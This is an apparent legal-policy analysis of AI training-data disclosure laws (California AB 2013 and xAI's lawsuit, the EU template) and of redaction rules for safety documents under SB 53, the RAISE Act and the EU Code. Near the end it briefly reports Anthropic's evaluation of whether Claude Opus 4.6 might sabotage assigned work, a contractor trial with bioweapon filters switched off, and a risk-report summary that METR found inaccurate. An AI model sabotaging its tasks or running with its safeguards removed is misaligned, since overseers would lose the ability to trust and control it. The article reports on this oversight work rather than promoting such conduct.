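*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claimed trade secrets in the sources and sizes of xAI's datasets and in its methods of cleaning and refining them. It used legal data to show why sources are valuable. Most developers would think of using court websites, but some might also use Justia, a free legal information site, or the Government Publishing Office. Another might assemble a private collection of lawyers' briefs on common questions. If rivals learned of a useful source they had missed, they would try to get it too. Knowing how much data xAI uses would help them see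 what they lack, and knowing how it cleans the data would show them what it considers worth keeping.

The company described confidentiality agreements, storage locations known only to those who need them, access that expires when a project ends, and simulated security breaches. These precautions would probably satisfy the requirement of reasonable measures. It is harder to judge whether the information has value because rivals lack it without knowing what the information is. An unusual source could easily be valuable, but a rough range for the size of a dataset would be much less useful to a competitor.

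xAI also complained that it could not tell what the law demanded. Its motion asked whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, its complaint asked whether a developer could simply name "the Internet" as a source, or had to list sources such as the Library of Congress. This sits awkwardly with the trade secret claim, since a company that can't tell how much detail the law requires will struggle to prove that it requires secrets. xAI's answer was that uncertainty would push cautious developers to reveal more than they had to.

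### Why the judge refused to suspend the law

On 4 March 2026, Judge Bernal of the federal court for central California denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against the company during the case. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

The judge accepted that xAI was entitled to sue. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that California had declined to rule out enforcement against xAI, which had complied only in part and plainly wanted to disclose no more. California could have weakened xAI's case by declaring that the company's short summary was enough.

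The trade secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had described its secrets too abstractly. Judge Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But xAI had conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use", and it had not alleged that its datasets were unique or much larger or smaller than its rivals', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

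Pathway had made a similar objection to OpenEvidence's claim about its system prompt. Like OpenEvidence, xAI could have filed a description under seal that identified one unusual source and explained how a rival would use its name. A better-documented claim could therefore still succeed, and the ruling does not establish that summaries of training data can never reveal trade secrets.

The vagueness claim also failed. The judge noted that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint, and that the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list of topics. He left some questions for later, including whether the law covers only data used to train a model or everything used to develop it.

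xAI came closest on free speech, where the judge found a "distinct possibility" that it would win. He did not say this about the trade secret claim.

### When does forced disclosure become a taking?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. If the government seizes or physically occupies property, a court will normally find a "per se" taking, meaning that it doesn't weigh any other factors. A regulation that reduces the property's value but leaves the owner in possession may also be a taking, which a court decides by balancing several factors.

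The balancing test comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978). New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The Supreme Court found no taking. It considered the economic harm to the owner, how much the rule interfered with the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action.

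xAI argued for a per se taking first. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court had found one where California let union organisers onto farms, because the rule took away the owners' right to exclude people. xAI reasoned that the right to exclude is the whole of a trade secret, so compulsory publication takes everything. Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won a per se claim over a trade secret. He also notes that publication would extinguish the secret instead of transferring it to the government. xAI replied to this kind of objection with *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), in which the Supreme Court required compensation for liens, or legal claims on property, that government action had made worthless.

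Even if destruction counts, the per se claim requires that what the law makes a company publish directly match what the company owns. Hattingh doubts that xAI can show this, since a general statement that it filters its data would not reveal how. The balancing test gives xAI a better chance because it does not require the law to destroy the secret completely. Three decisions show how courts have applied this test to trade secrets.

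In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto challenged a federal pesticide law. To sell a pesticide, a company had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit data on health, safety and environmental effects. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing such data. The law let the EPA disclose much of it to the public and use it when considering competitors' applications.

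The Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property, but whether disclosure could be a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Before 22 October 1972, federal law gave Monsanto no firm promise of confidentiality, so the company could not reasonably have expected it. From then until the end of September 1978, the statute let companies mark data as trade secrets and barred the agency from disclosing them, so disclosing data submitted in that period could be a taking. From October 1978, companies had notice under an amended statute that the agency could disclose their data, so a company that still submitted data in exchange for permission to sell had no takings claim.

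*Monsanto* also limits what counts as harm. The Court reasoned in a footnote that a company has not had a trade secret taken if it loses sales because published data reveal its product's harmful side effects, since that loss comes from customers valuing the product less, not from competitors learning a secret. The same would apply if users abandoned a chatbot after learning that it had trained on personal information.

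In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a divided federal appeals court in Boston held that the ingredient provisions of a Massachusetts tobacco law were an unconstitutional taking. The provisions required tobacco companies to report each brand's added ingredients in descending order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if doing so could reduce public health risks. The lead opinion reasoned that the lists would make it far easier for competitors to copy the recipes, and that Massachusetts needed to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before destroying valuable secrets. It did not accept that allowing companies to keep selling a lawful product was a fair exchange for the secrets.

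The third decision, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), is binding on the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states and is hearing xAI's appeal. Oregon requires drug companies to report information about large price increases, and it withholds trade secrets from publication unless the public interest requires disclosure. The drug industry's trade association argued that this public-interest exception was a taking on its face, meaning that it was unlawful however officials used it. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, although it accepted that disclosing a secret can destroy its entire value.

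*Stolfi* helps California because it shows that a claim of trade secrecy does not automatically defeat a disclosure law. However, Oregon officials must consider whether the public interest requires a particular disclosure, while AB 2013 requires no such inquiry. xAI pointed to this difference. In Oregon, a company could also challenge a particular disclosure later, once there is a specific secret and a specific public interest to weigh.

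In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views on *Stolfi*, a step it takes when considering whether to hear a case. A request for a stay was still pending on 22 July, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed in support of California in xAI's case. If the Court hears *Stolfi*, it could change the law that both sides rely on.

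### How AB 2013 fares under the balancing test

xAI's best argument for economic harm is that competition in AI depends on small advantages, and rivals can act very quickly on information about data. Once the name of a valuable source is public, anyone can try to license it, and xAI can't make the name secret again. A useful summary would also save competitors the cost of investigating sources that xAI had already tested. In its September 2026 reply on appeal, reported by Popular AI, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

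California can answer that the harm depends on details the law does not require. Massachusetts demanded a ranked list of ingredients for each cigarette brand, from which a chemist might get close to the recipe. A developer that says it trained a model on public web pages, licensed material and synthetic text gives a competitor nothing comparable, because it does not reveal the proportions, the filters or the order in which the material was used. On the evidence so far, California has the stronger argument, although that argument would weaken if officials began to demand the names of individual suppliers.

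**The character of the government's action.** xAI pointed out that the law requires disclosure from everyone, with no way to mark anything as confidential and no inquiry into whether the public needs the information. It argued that disclosure would mainly benefit competitors, because consumers care how a model performs and lack the expertise to judge its datasets. It even claimed that the law serves no public purpose. If a court agreed, California could not save the law by paying compensation, because the Constitution allows takings only for public use.

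This goes too far, because some facts about training data matter to people who will never build a model. A doctor might want to know whether a model was trained on recent medical literature. A user might want to avoid a product trained on personal information. Hattingh adds that knowing the sources can help researchers assess whether somebody has planted harmful material in them. It can also help them assess contamination, which is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. A model trained on the answers may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure, so an outside evaluator needs to know about the training data to interpret the result.

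A very general summary does little for any of these people. An evaluator can't learn from the phrase "public internet data" whether a particular test was included. Hattingh acknowledges that California might meet some of the public interest by having developers report confidentially to a regulator. That would work well for investigating contamination but would not help a person choosing between two chatbots.

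xAI argued that when it began developing models in the spring of 2023, it could not reasonably have expected California to destroy a kind of property the state had long recognised. At that time, both state and federal law protected trade secrets, and California had no law on disclosing AI training data. A legislator introduced the disclosure law, AB 2013, in January 2024, and the governor signed it that September.

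California can reply that trade secret law protects a company against thieves and disloyal employees but has never guaranteed that the state won't require disclosure. Hattingh observes that California already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides. A company entering a new and largely unregulated industry could expect rules to follow. Under *Monsanto*, the companies with the strongest claim had an explicit promise of confidentiality in the statute, and xAI had nothing equivalent. But xAI, unlike Monsanto, had not given its data to the government, so it had no reason to ask for such a promise.

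If a court divided xAI's information by date, as the Supreme Court divided Monsanto's, the answer could differ by model. xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023, before the bill existed, and Grok-2 in August 2024, a month before it became law. Grok-3 and Grok-4 came out in February and July 2025, when the company could read the obligations that would apply to them. Its claim should therefore be strongest for Grok-1 and weakest for Grok-4, though the distinction would be less clear if xAI had reused data collected in 2023 to train its later models. The law's reach back to 2022 matters less to xAI than to older companies, because xAI had not started work then.

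Even a successful takings claim might not stop California's AB 2013. The Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that a company cannot block a taking for public use if it can sue for compensation afterwards, and it repeated the principle in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019). xAI objected that AB 2013 provides no way to pay compensation, and cited a 2023 decision by another federal appeals court that let drug makers seek an injunction against a Minnesota law. If money is the remedy, a court would have to estimate the value of a secret that the state had already made public. The prospect of paying many developers might lead California to narrow the law anyway.

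### The free speech claim and the appeal

The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced, but the strength of that protection depends on the kind of speech. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that dictate what a speaker must communicate. The state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and few laws meet that standard. Commercial speech gets less protection. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary. A still more lenient test, from *Zauderer* (1985), applies to some disclosures of factual and uncontroversial information.

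Judge Bernal thought AB 2013 probably regulated commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use to choose between AI products. He considered *Central Hudson* a better fit than *Zauderer*, which the Supreme Court had rarely applied outside misleading advertising. He wrote that xAI's suggestion that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries "strains credulity". But he thought a fuller record might show that the summaries were of limited use, or that California had required more than it needed. He therefore saw a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would win.

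xAI appealed. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it argued that California had relied only on "consumer curiosity", which even the judge accepted was not a sufficient interest. It said he had speculated that the state might later prove something better. In its original motion xAI had also relied on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. That law required companies to explain how they treated categories such as hate speech and disinformation, on which people disagree politically. The source and date of a dataset are much closer to plain facts.

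California's attorney general called the required disclosures "classic commercial speech" in July, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compared a training data summary to an ingredient label and urged the court to apply *Zauderer*. The comparison helps California on the speech claim, since courts have upheld many product labels, but it helps less on the takings claim, because *Philip Morris* was also about ingredients. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, also supported California. It argued in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that transparency laws which give people accurate information about products should face a relaxed standard of review.

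A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal ends, and developers must comply with the law in the meantime.

California has argued that the law does not require developers to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). The more general the required summaries are, the easier this is to believe. But to answer the free speech objection, the state also has to show that the same summaries tell consumers something useful. Both can be true for some topics. Whether a model was trained on personal information may matter a great deal to a user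 and be of no use to a competitor. A detailed account of data cleaning would be more useful to the competitor.

A court could therefore treat AB 2013's twelve topics differently from one another, perhaps allowing the simple factual questions and restricting the open-ended ones. The Ninth Circuit recently did something similar with California's climate disclosure laws. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

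The free speech claim could do more damage to transparency than the trade secret claim because it does not depend on secrecy. If xAI won on free speech grounds, a company might resist publishing facts that no competitor could use, including merely embarrassing ones. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, warns that xAI's broader arguments could also threaten disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection. A takings ruling would be easier to work around, since a legislature could pay compensation, exempt trade secrets or ask for less detail.

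### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI published

OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries of their training data without suing. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and groups the data into broad categories, including public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of data collection to around 2018. Sokhansanj found both summaries general, especially OpenAI's.

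Anthropic had already disclosed similar categories in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which listed public internet data, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had agreed to its use, and data generated within the company. Repeating them for California would have revealed no secrets. xAI's summary also uses broad groups, such as public internet data, third-party material and user data.

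In these descriptions, the companies confirm that they use several kinds of data, which may include users' conversations. The illustrator cannot learn from them whether Grok trained on her drawing, nor can an evaluator learn whether a particular test was in the data. A rival would learn little from them. None of the three companies has publicly shown that its summary harmed it, and California's lawyers argue that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish.

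The absence of proven harm is good evidence that summaries this general are safe for developers, but weaker evidence about what would happen if California demanded more detail. A competitor that found a new source of data by reading a rival's summary would be unlikely to announce it, so some harm could go unnoticed. But xAI is in the best position to explain what it would lose, and so far it has relied mainly on its own witnesses' statements about what competitors would do.

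Sokhansanj points out that if California accepted summaries like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, xAI would have to show why providing a similar summary would harm it when those companies had provided theirs without apparent difficulty. The law would then be easier to defend against a takings claim but would do less for the public.

### The European template

The European Union also requires a public summary, but is more specific about its contents. Under its AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. According to the Act's recitals, the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, and should take due account of trade secrets. In July 2025 the European Commission published a template for providers to fill in.

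The Commission protects trade secrets mainly by varying the detail it asks for. Providers give the amount of training data in wide bands, which for text are under 1 billion tokens (the fragments of words that models process), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Providers must name large public datasets, but for material licensed from rights holders they need only disclose that they have such licences and the type of content covered. They do not have to publish the proportions in which they mixed their sources.

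The template requires much more detail about data collected from the web than California's general summaries do. Providers must list the top 10 per cent of the internet domains they collected from, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that collected text from one million domains would have to list 100,000 of them. Copyright owners could check the list for their own sites, and evaluators could check it for sites that host test questions.

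Some sources would still remain secret, because the list ranks domains by volume and might leave out a small specialist site with unusually good material. xAI's example of a developer who finds a legal source that others have overlooked fits this case. The bulk of a web collection is less likely to surprise competitors, who can crawl the same large sites themselves.

Complying with EU disclosure rules also weakens a developer's position in California. Once the developer has published a list of domains for the EU, those names are no longer secret anywhere, so it cannot claim that California would be taking a trade secret by requiring the same information. European developers have weaker grounds for objecting to begin with, because the EU's trade secrets directive leaves in place laws that require disclosure in the public interest.

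The template also makes an allowance for older models that AB 2013 does not. Providers whose models were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries. If recovering some of the information is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, they may leave it out as long as they identify and justify the gap. xAI had complained that tracing the data behind every model since 2022 would take substantial time and money, and more of both for older models.

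## What may developers redact from their published safety documents, and who checks?

California's training data law has no exemption for trade secrets, but its law on catastrophic AI risks, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), does. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety documents but lets them remove trade secrets first. New York has adopted almost the same rule, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers allows something similar. In both states, the developer decides what to remove, and no official has to read the full text. The EU's regulator receives the full text from companies that sign the code, while the public gets a summary at most.

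### California's rule, step by step

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to "frontier" developers, meaning those who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which is its plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. It may put these in the model's system card.

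The developer may redact whatever is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe and justify each redaction as far as possible without revealing what the redaction protects. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years.

Suppose a company has tested whether its model would help somebody sabotage a power grid. It could black out the passage on how it built the test tasks, note that it contained a trade secret about test design, and file the full version. It would have more trouble blacking out the result, because the Act expressly asks for a summary of results and a poor score for a model already on sale is unlikely to qualify as a trade secret.

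Nobody has to approve a developer's redactions. The Act requires the developer to keep the full text but sets up no procedure for an official to request it. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document", and an unnecessary redaction arguably makes a document non-compliant. But the attorney general would first have to suspect that a redaction was unnecessary, and the main clue would be the developer's own description of what it removed. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The Act also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

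Some information goes to the state but never reaches the public. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, usually within 15 days. The right to redact covers documents that a developer "publishes", so on its face it does not extend to these submissions. But these submissions and reports from employees are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents.

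The legislature justified this exemption on the ground that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. It dealt with trade secrets separately. Officials must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets before they pass incident or employee reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The Office's annual reports on incidents, which begin in January 2027, must also omit trade secrets.

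### How New York's rule became California's

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The first version of New York's RAISE Act let the state see more of what developers redacted. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a developer had to keep the unredacted safety protocol for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years, and send the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Hattingh notes that the bill as drafted also let both offices request the unredacted version. The governor then negotiated changes with lawmakers, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety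 Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that text based on California's law replaced much of the original.

The redaction clause in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) now matches California's almost word for word, with the same grounds for redaction, duty to explain and five-year retention period. The change to the retention period could matter for a long-lived model. If a developer redacted a document in 2027 and sold the model until 2035, the first version of the act would have required it to keep the full text until 2040. Under the final version, it could presumably discard the text in 2032, while the model was still in use.

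New York kept some powers that California lacks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and can write rules under it, including one requiring developers to send it their frontier AI frameworks. If the office required unredacted copies, state officials would see the material withheld from the public. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

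Like California, New York exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from public records requests. Its list of exemptions does not mention frameworks, so a framework sent under a new rule would depend for protection on the general trade secret exemption in the state's public records law. New York's office also has more freedom to share reports with other agencies, because it "may consider" the risk to trade secrets when it does so, while California's officials must consider it.

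### What the European regulator sees

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not itself require companies to publish a safety framework. The European Commission's July 2025 Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused.

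Companies that sign agree to give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of their framework and a detailed report on each model. They agree to publish summaries of these documents only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken the companies' safeguards. Sensitive commercial information is a wider category than trade secrets, because a company can have good commercial reasons to hide a fact that fails the legal test for a trade secret.

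Companies can risk showing the AI Office more than they publish because Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities must also request only the data they strictly need and keep those data secure. The article preserves the exceptions in the trade secrets directive, such as the one for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

The AI Act's fines are much larger than the American ones. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the fines are for breaking the Act, and a company that cuts too much from a public summary has broken only a voluntary code. The Commission could ask a provider for more information and fine it for refusing, but this would help the Commission more than the public.

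| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer may remove | Trade secrets; details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects | The same | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |
| Who sees the full text | Nobody outside the company by right | Nobody by right, but the state office may make rules on sending it frameworks | The AI Office, if the company has signed the code |
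| Who may contest a redaction | The attorney general, by suing over a non-compliant document | The attorney general, in the same way | No special procedure; the Commission can demand information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for breaches of the Act |

### Hattingh's objection

Two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, Hattingh criticised the redaction clauses in four state bills, from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. He accepted that AI companies have valuable secrets that deserve protection, but objected that the bills settled every conflict between secrecy and safety in advance, in favour of secrecy.

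A developer can redact honestly, comply fully with the law, and still leave the public unable to judge a safety test, because the test's method may be both the most informative fact about it and a real trade secret. Dishonest redactions are also hard to catch, since a company can usually make some argument for a trade secret even when its real reason for withholding a passage is embarrassment. The Illinois and Michigan bills would have had an outside auditor review redactions once a year, but Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle disputed claims.

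He also thought the exemptions could constrain later legislatures, because takings claims depend partly on a company's reasonable expectations. If a state always lets companies withhold trade secrets, even when lives are at stake, companies may come to expect that it always will. They could then demand compensation if the state removed the exemptions.

This is the most speculative part of Hattingh's argument. Monsanto had an express promise of confidentiality, whereas SB 53 simply does not require developers to disclose certain details. A developer would struggle to show that permission to redact under one statute was a promise of secrecy under a later one. But Hattingh points out that the court in *Philip Morris* found a reasonable expectation of secrecy without any promise, because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. After ten years of unchallenged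 redactions, a court might see a similar tradition for AI developers.

Hattingh proposed two changes. The first is a public-interest exception that would bar developers from redacting a trade secret if people needed the information to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Developers could still redact the information on other grounds, such as national security, and the law could name things that always stay secret, such as model weights. Similarly, a federal bill on AI liability offered developers legal protection in return for disclosure and allowed them to redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety.

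Under the second change, the developer would submit its redactions and its reasons to the attorney general, who would check them against the legal standard. If the attorney general objected, the developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way to tell the public what it needed to know, and would then publish a revised document. Hattingh considers the exception more important than this review because it also sets expectations for the future. He concedes that the exception alone may change little, since the developer would still judge its own redactions.

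Neither state adopted either proposal. New York even dropped the access to unredacted protocols that its first version had included, although the state's new office could restore some of that access by making rules.

### The case for leaving the exemption alone

One reply is that without such concessions there would have been no law to improve. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the concessions the bill's supporters made to its opponents. They dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and moved risk assessments of internally used models from public documents to confidential reports. Anthropic supported the bill, but two industry groups still opposed it and three more, including the state chamber of commerce, wanted further amendments.

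Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* takes a similar view of the politics. It rates the law "vague" on accountability, partly because the law doesn't require audits, but notes that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that required them.

This history shows that compromise helped SB 53 pass, but it is weaker evidence that the redaction clause in particular was a necessary concession. That clause was already in the bill before the September amendments, and a statement quoted in an analysis for the California Legislature presented publication "in redacted form to protect intellectual property" as part of the bill's design. SB 1047 had allowed redactions too, but Newsom vetoed it. Nobody can say whether SB 53 would have become law with Hattingh's exception added, but audits and fines seem to have worried its opponents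 at least as much.

The stronger reply is a legal one, that a developer making xAI's takings argument against SB 53 would have to explain why it had not redacted the secret. The redaction exemption does not protect the law in the same way against a free speech claim, because that claim does not depend on secrecy.

Hattingh's exception would weaken this defence, because it would sometimes force a company to publish a real trade secret. The exception would be safer combined with his other proposal, a hearing before each disclosure, because the law would then resemble the Oregon drug pricing law that the Ninth Circuit upheld in *Stolfi*. That would give California a good precedent unless the Supreme Court decides otherwise.

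Six weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reported that companies were unsure how to protect their trade secrets under the law, despite the exemption. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the publication that the companies the law covers were "basically already doing these things". If she is right, the law mostly made existing practices mandatory, and those practices already included companies deciding for themselves what to leave out of their published documents.

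### A claimed secret before a neutral judge

European law already does something close to Hattingh's second proposal in a different field. In February 2025 the EU's highest court, the CJEU, decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. CK used her right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, to ask how the assessment worked.

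The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to tell her. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from saying more than it already had. It lost in 2019 but still told her nothing further, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it considered that the firm had said enough. When the dispute reached another Austrian court, the judges noticed that the information CK had received indicated very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. She could not find out why, because the firm claimed the explanation was a trade secret.

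The CJEU held that CK was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. The firm did not have to hand over its algorithm, and doing so would not have been enough, since a complex formula explains nothing to most people. Telling her how much the result would have changed with different personal data might be enough, for example. A company can often give this kind of explanation without revealing anything a competitor could copy, so secrecy and disclosure may conflict less than they first appear to.

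If a person's right of access still conflicts with a trade secret, the company must give the information it claims is secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because EU law requires these interests to be weighed in each case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance. Under SB 53, by contrast, the existence of a trade secret is enough to justify a redaction.

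The ruling shows that officials can examine a trade secret without making it public, but it does not give anyone a right to see an AI developer's safety framework. It applies to people who want to understand an automated decision about themselves, not to a researcher worried about biological weapons. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* expects the ruling to burden supervisory authorities and to raise questions about when and how companies should consult them. A state attorney general reviewing technical redactions in dozens of safety documents would face the same problem, probably with fewer specialists.

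### What developers have removed in 2026

Nobody appears to have counted redactions across the industry since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, largely because it marks its redactions and has let outsiders comment on some of them. Readers may therefore learn little from these cases about companies that do neither.

In early 2026 Anthropic published a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people gave it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had removed five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although the company could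 have released part of one passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

On this evidence, Anthropic was not using secrecy to hide bad news, at least in that report. But METR also found that one of the four passages labelled as intellectual property contained none. The passage was commercially sensitive, which METR accepted as a fair reason to redact it. Commercial sensitivity alone would not justify a redaction in a document that SB 53 requires. The statute protects trade secrets, and a developer redacting on that ground would have to show that the passage met the legal definition.

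Anthropic's own rules are looser than the statute. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, Anthropic will try to minimise redactions in its regular risk reports, but may remove trade secrets "or other confidential business information", among other things. It promises to disclose every redaction and aim to justify each one briefly, but warns that these justifications will often be very general.

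The policy also requires outside review, but only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A report counts as significantly redacted if the redactions leave a reader unable to judge whether Anthropic's conclusions are right, which is close to the standard Hattingh proposed. However, Anthropic's leadership or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, decides whether a report meets this standard. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, calls "highly capable" a very high bar. Anthropic's other safeguard is that many employees receive the unredacted report and can object if the public version is misleading.

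Larger redactions have appeared in the regular reports. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 report lists one appendix only as "Appendix redacted", without giving its subject. Anthropic removed the entire account of one incident from its August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

One of Anthropic's own models, Mythos 5, criticized that redaction. Anthropic had given the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft left out or over-redacted anything. According to the model's review, which Anthropic published, the incident was among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave, the company could have printed a more abstract account, and "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called these criticisms fair. The review took 24 minutes,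 and a company's own product is hardly an independent critic, but Mythos 5 had seen the incident, unlike outside readers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can order an external review of these reports but had not done so when The Next Web wrote in August.

A redaction at least shows readers that something was removed. A developer can avoid redacting by writing in general terms from the start, which needs no legal ground or explanation. SB 53 makes this easy because it requires "summaries" of risk assessments and lets the developer write them.

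Checking redactions alone can miss problems with the evidence behind a report. The section of Anthropic's February report on AI systems automating research contained no redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. The report stated that none of them believed Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the relevant danger threshold. Through correspondence, METR learned that five had at first given less reassuring answers to a key question, as the model's system card had already mentioned, and that one of the five never directly answered it, even after Anthropic followed up. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) therefore called the published summary inaccurate, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

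Frontier AI frameworks are often vague as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored companies' frameworks against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Many elements were missing or described too vaguely for anyone to tell whether the company had kept its commitments.

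A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54 per cent on the same assessment. Competitors could already read about those practices in published frameworks, so describing them again would reveal little. Trade secrecy therefore cannot explain most of the gap between 18 and 54 per cent. Some companies may not follow the practices, and others may prefer not to make promises that a regulator could enforce.

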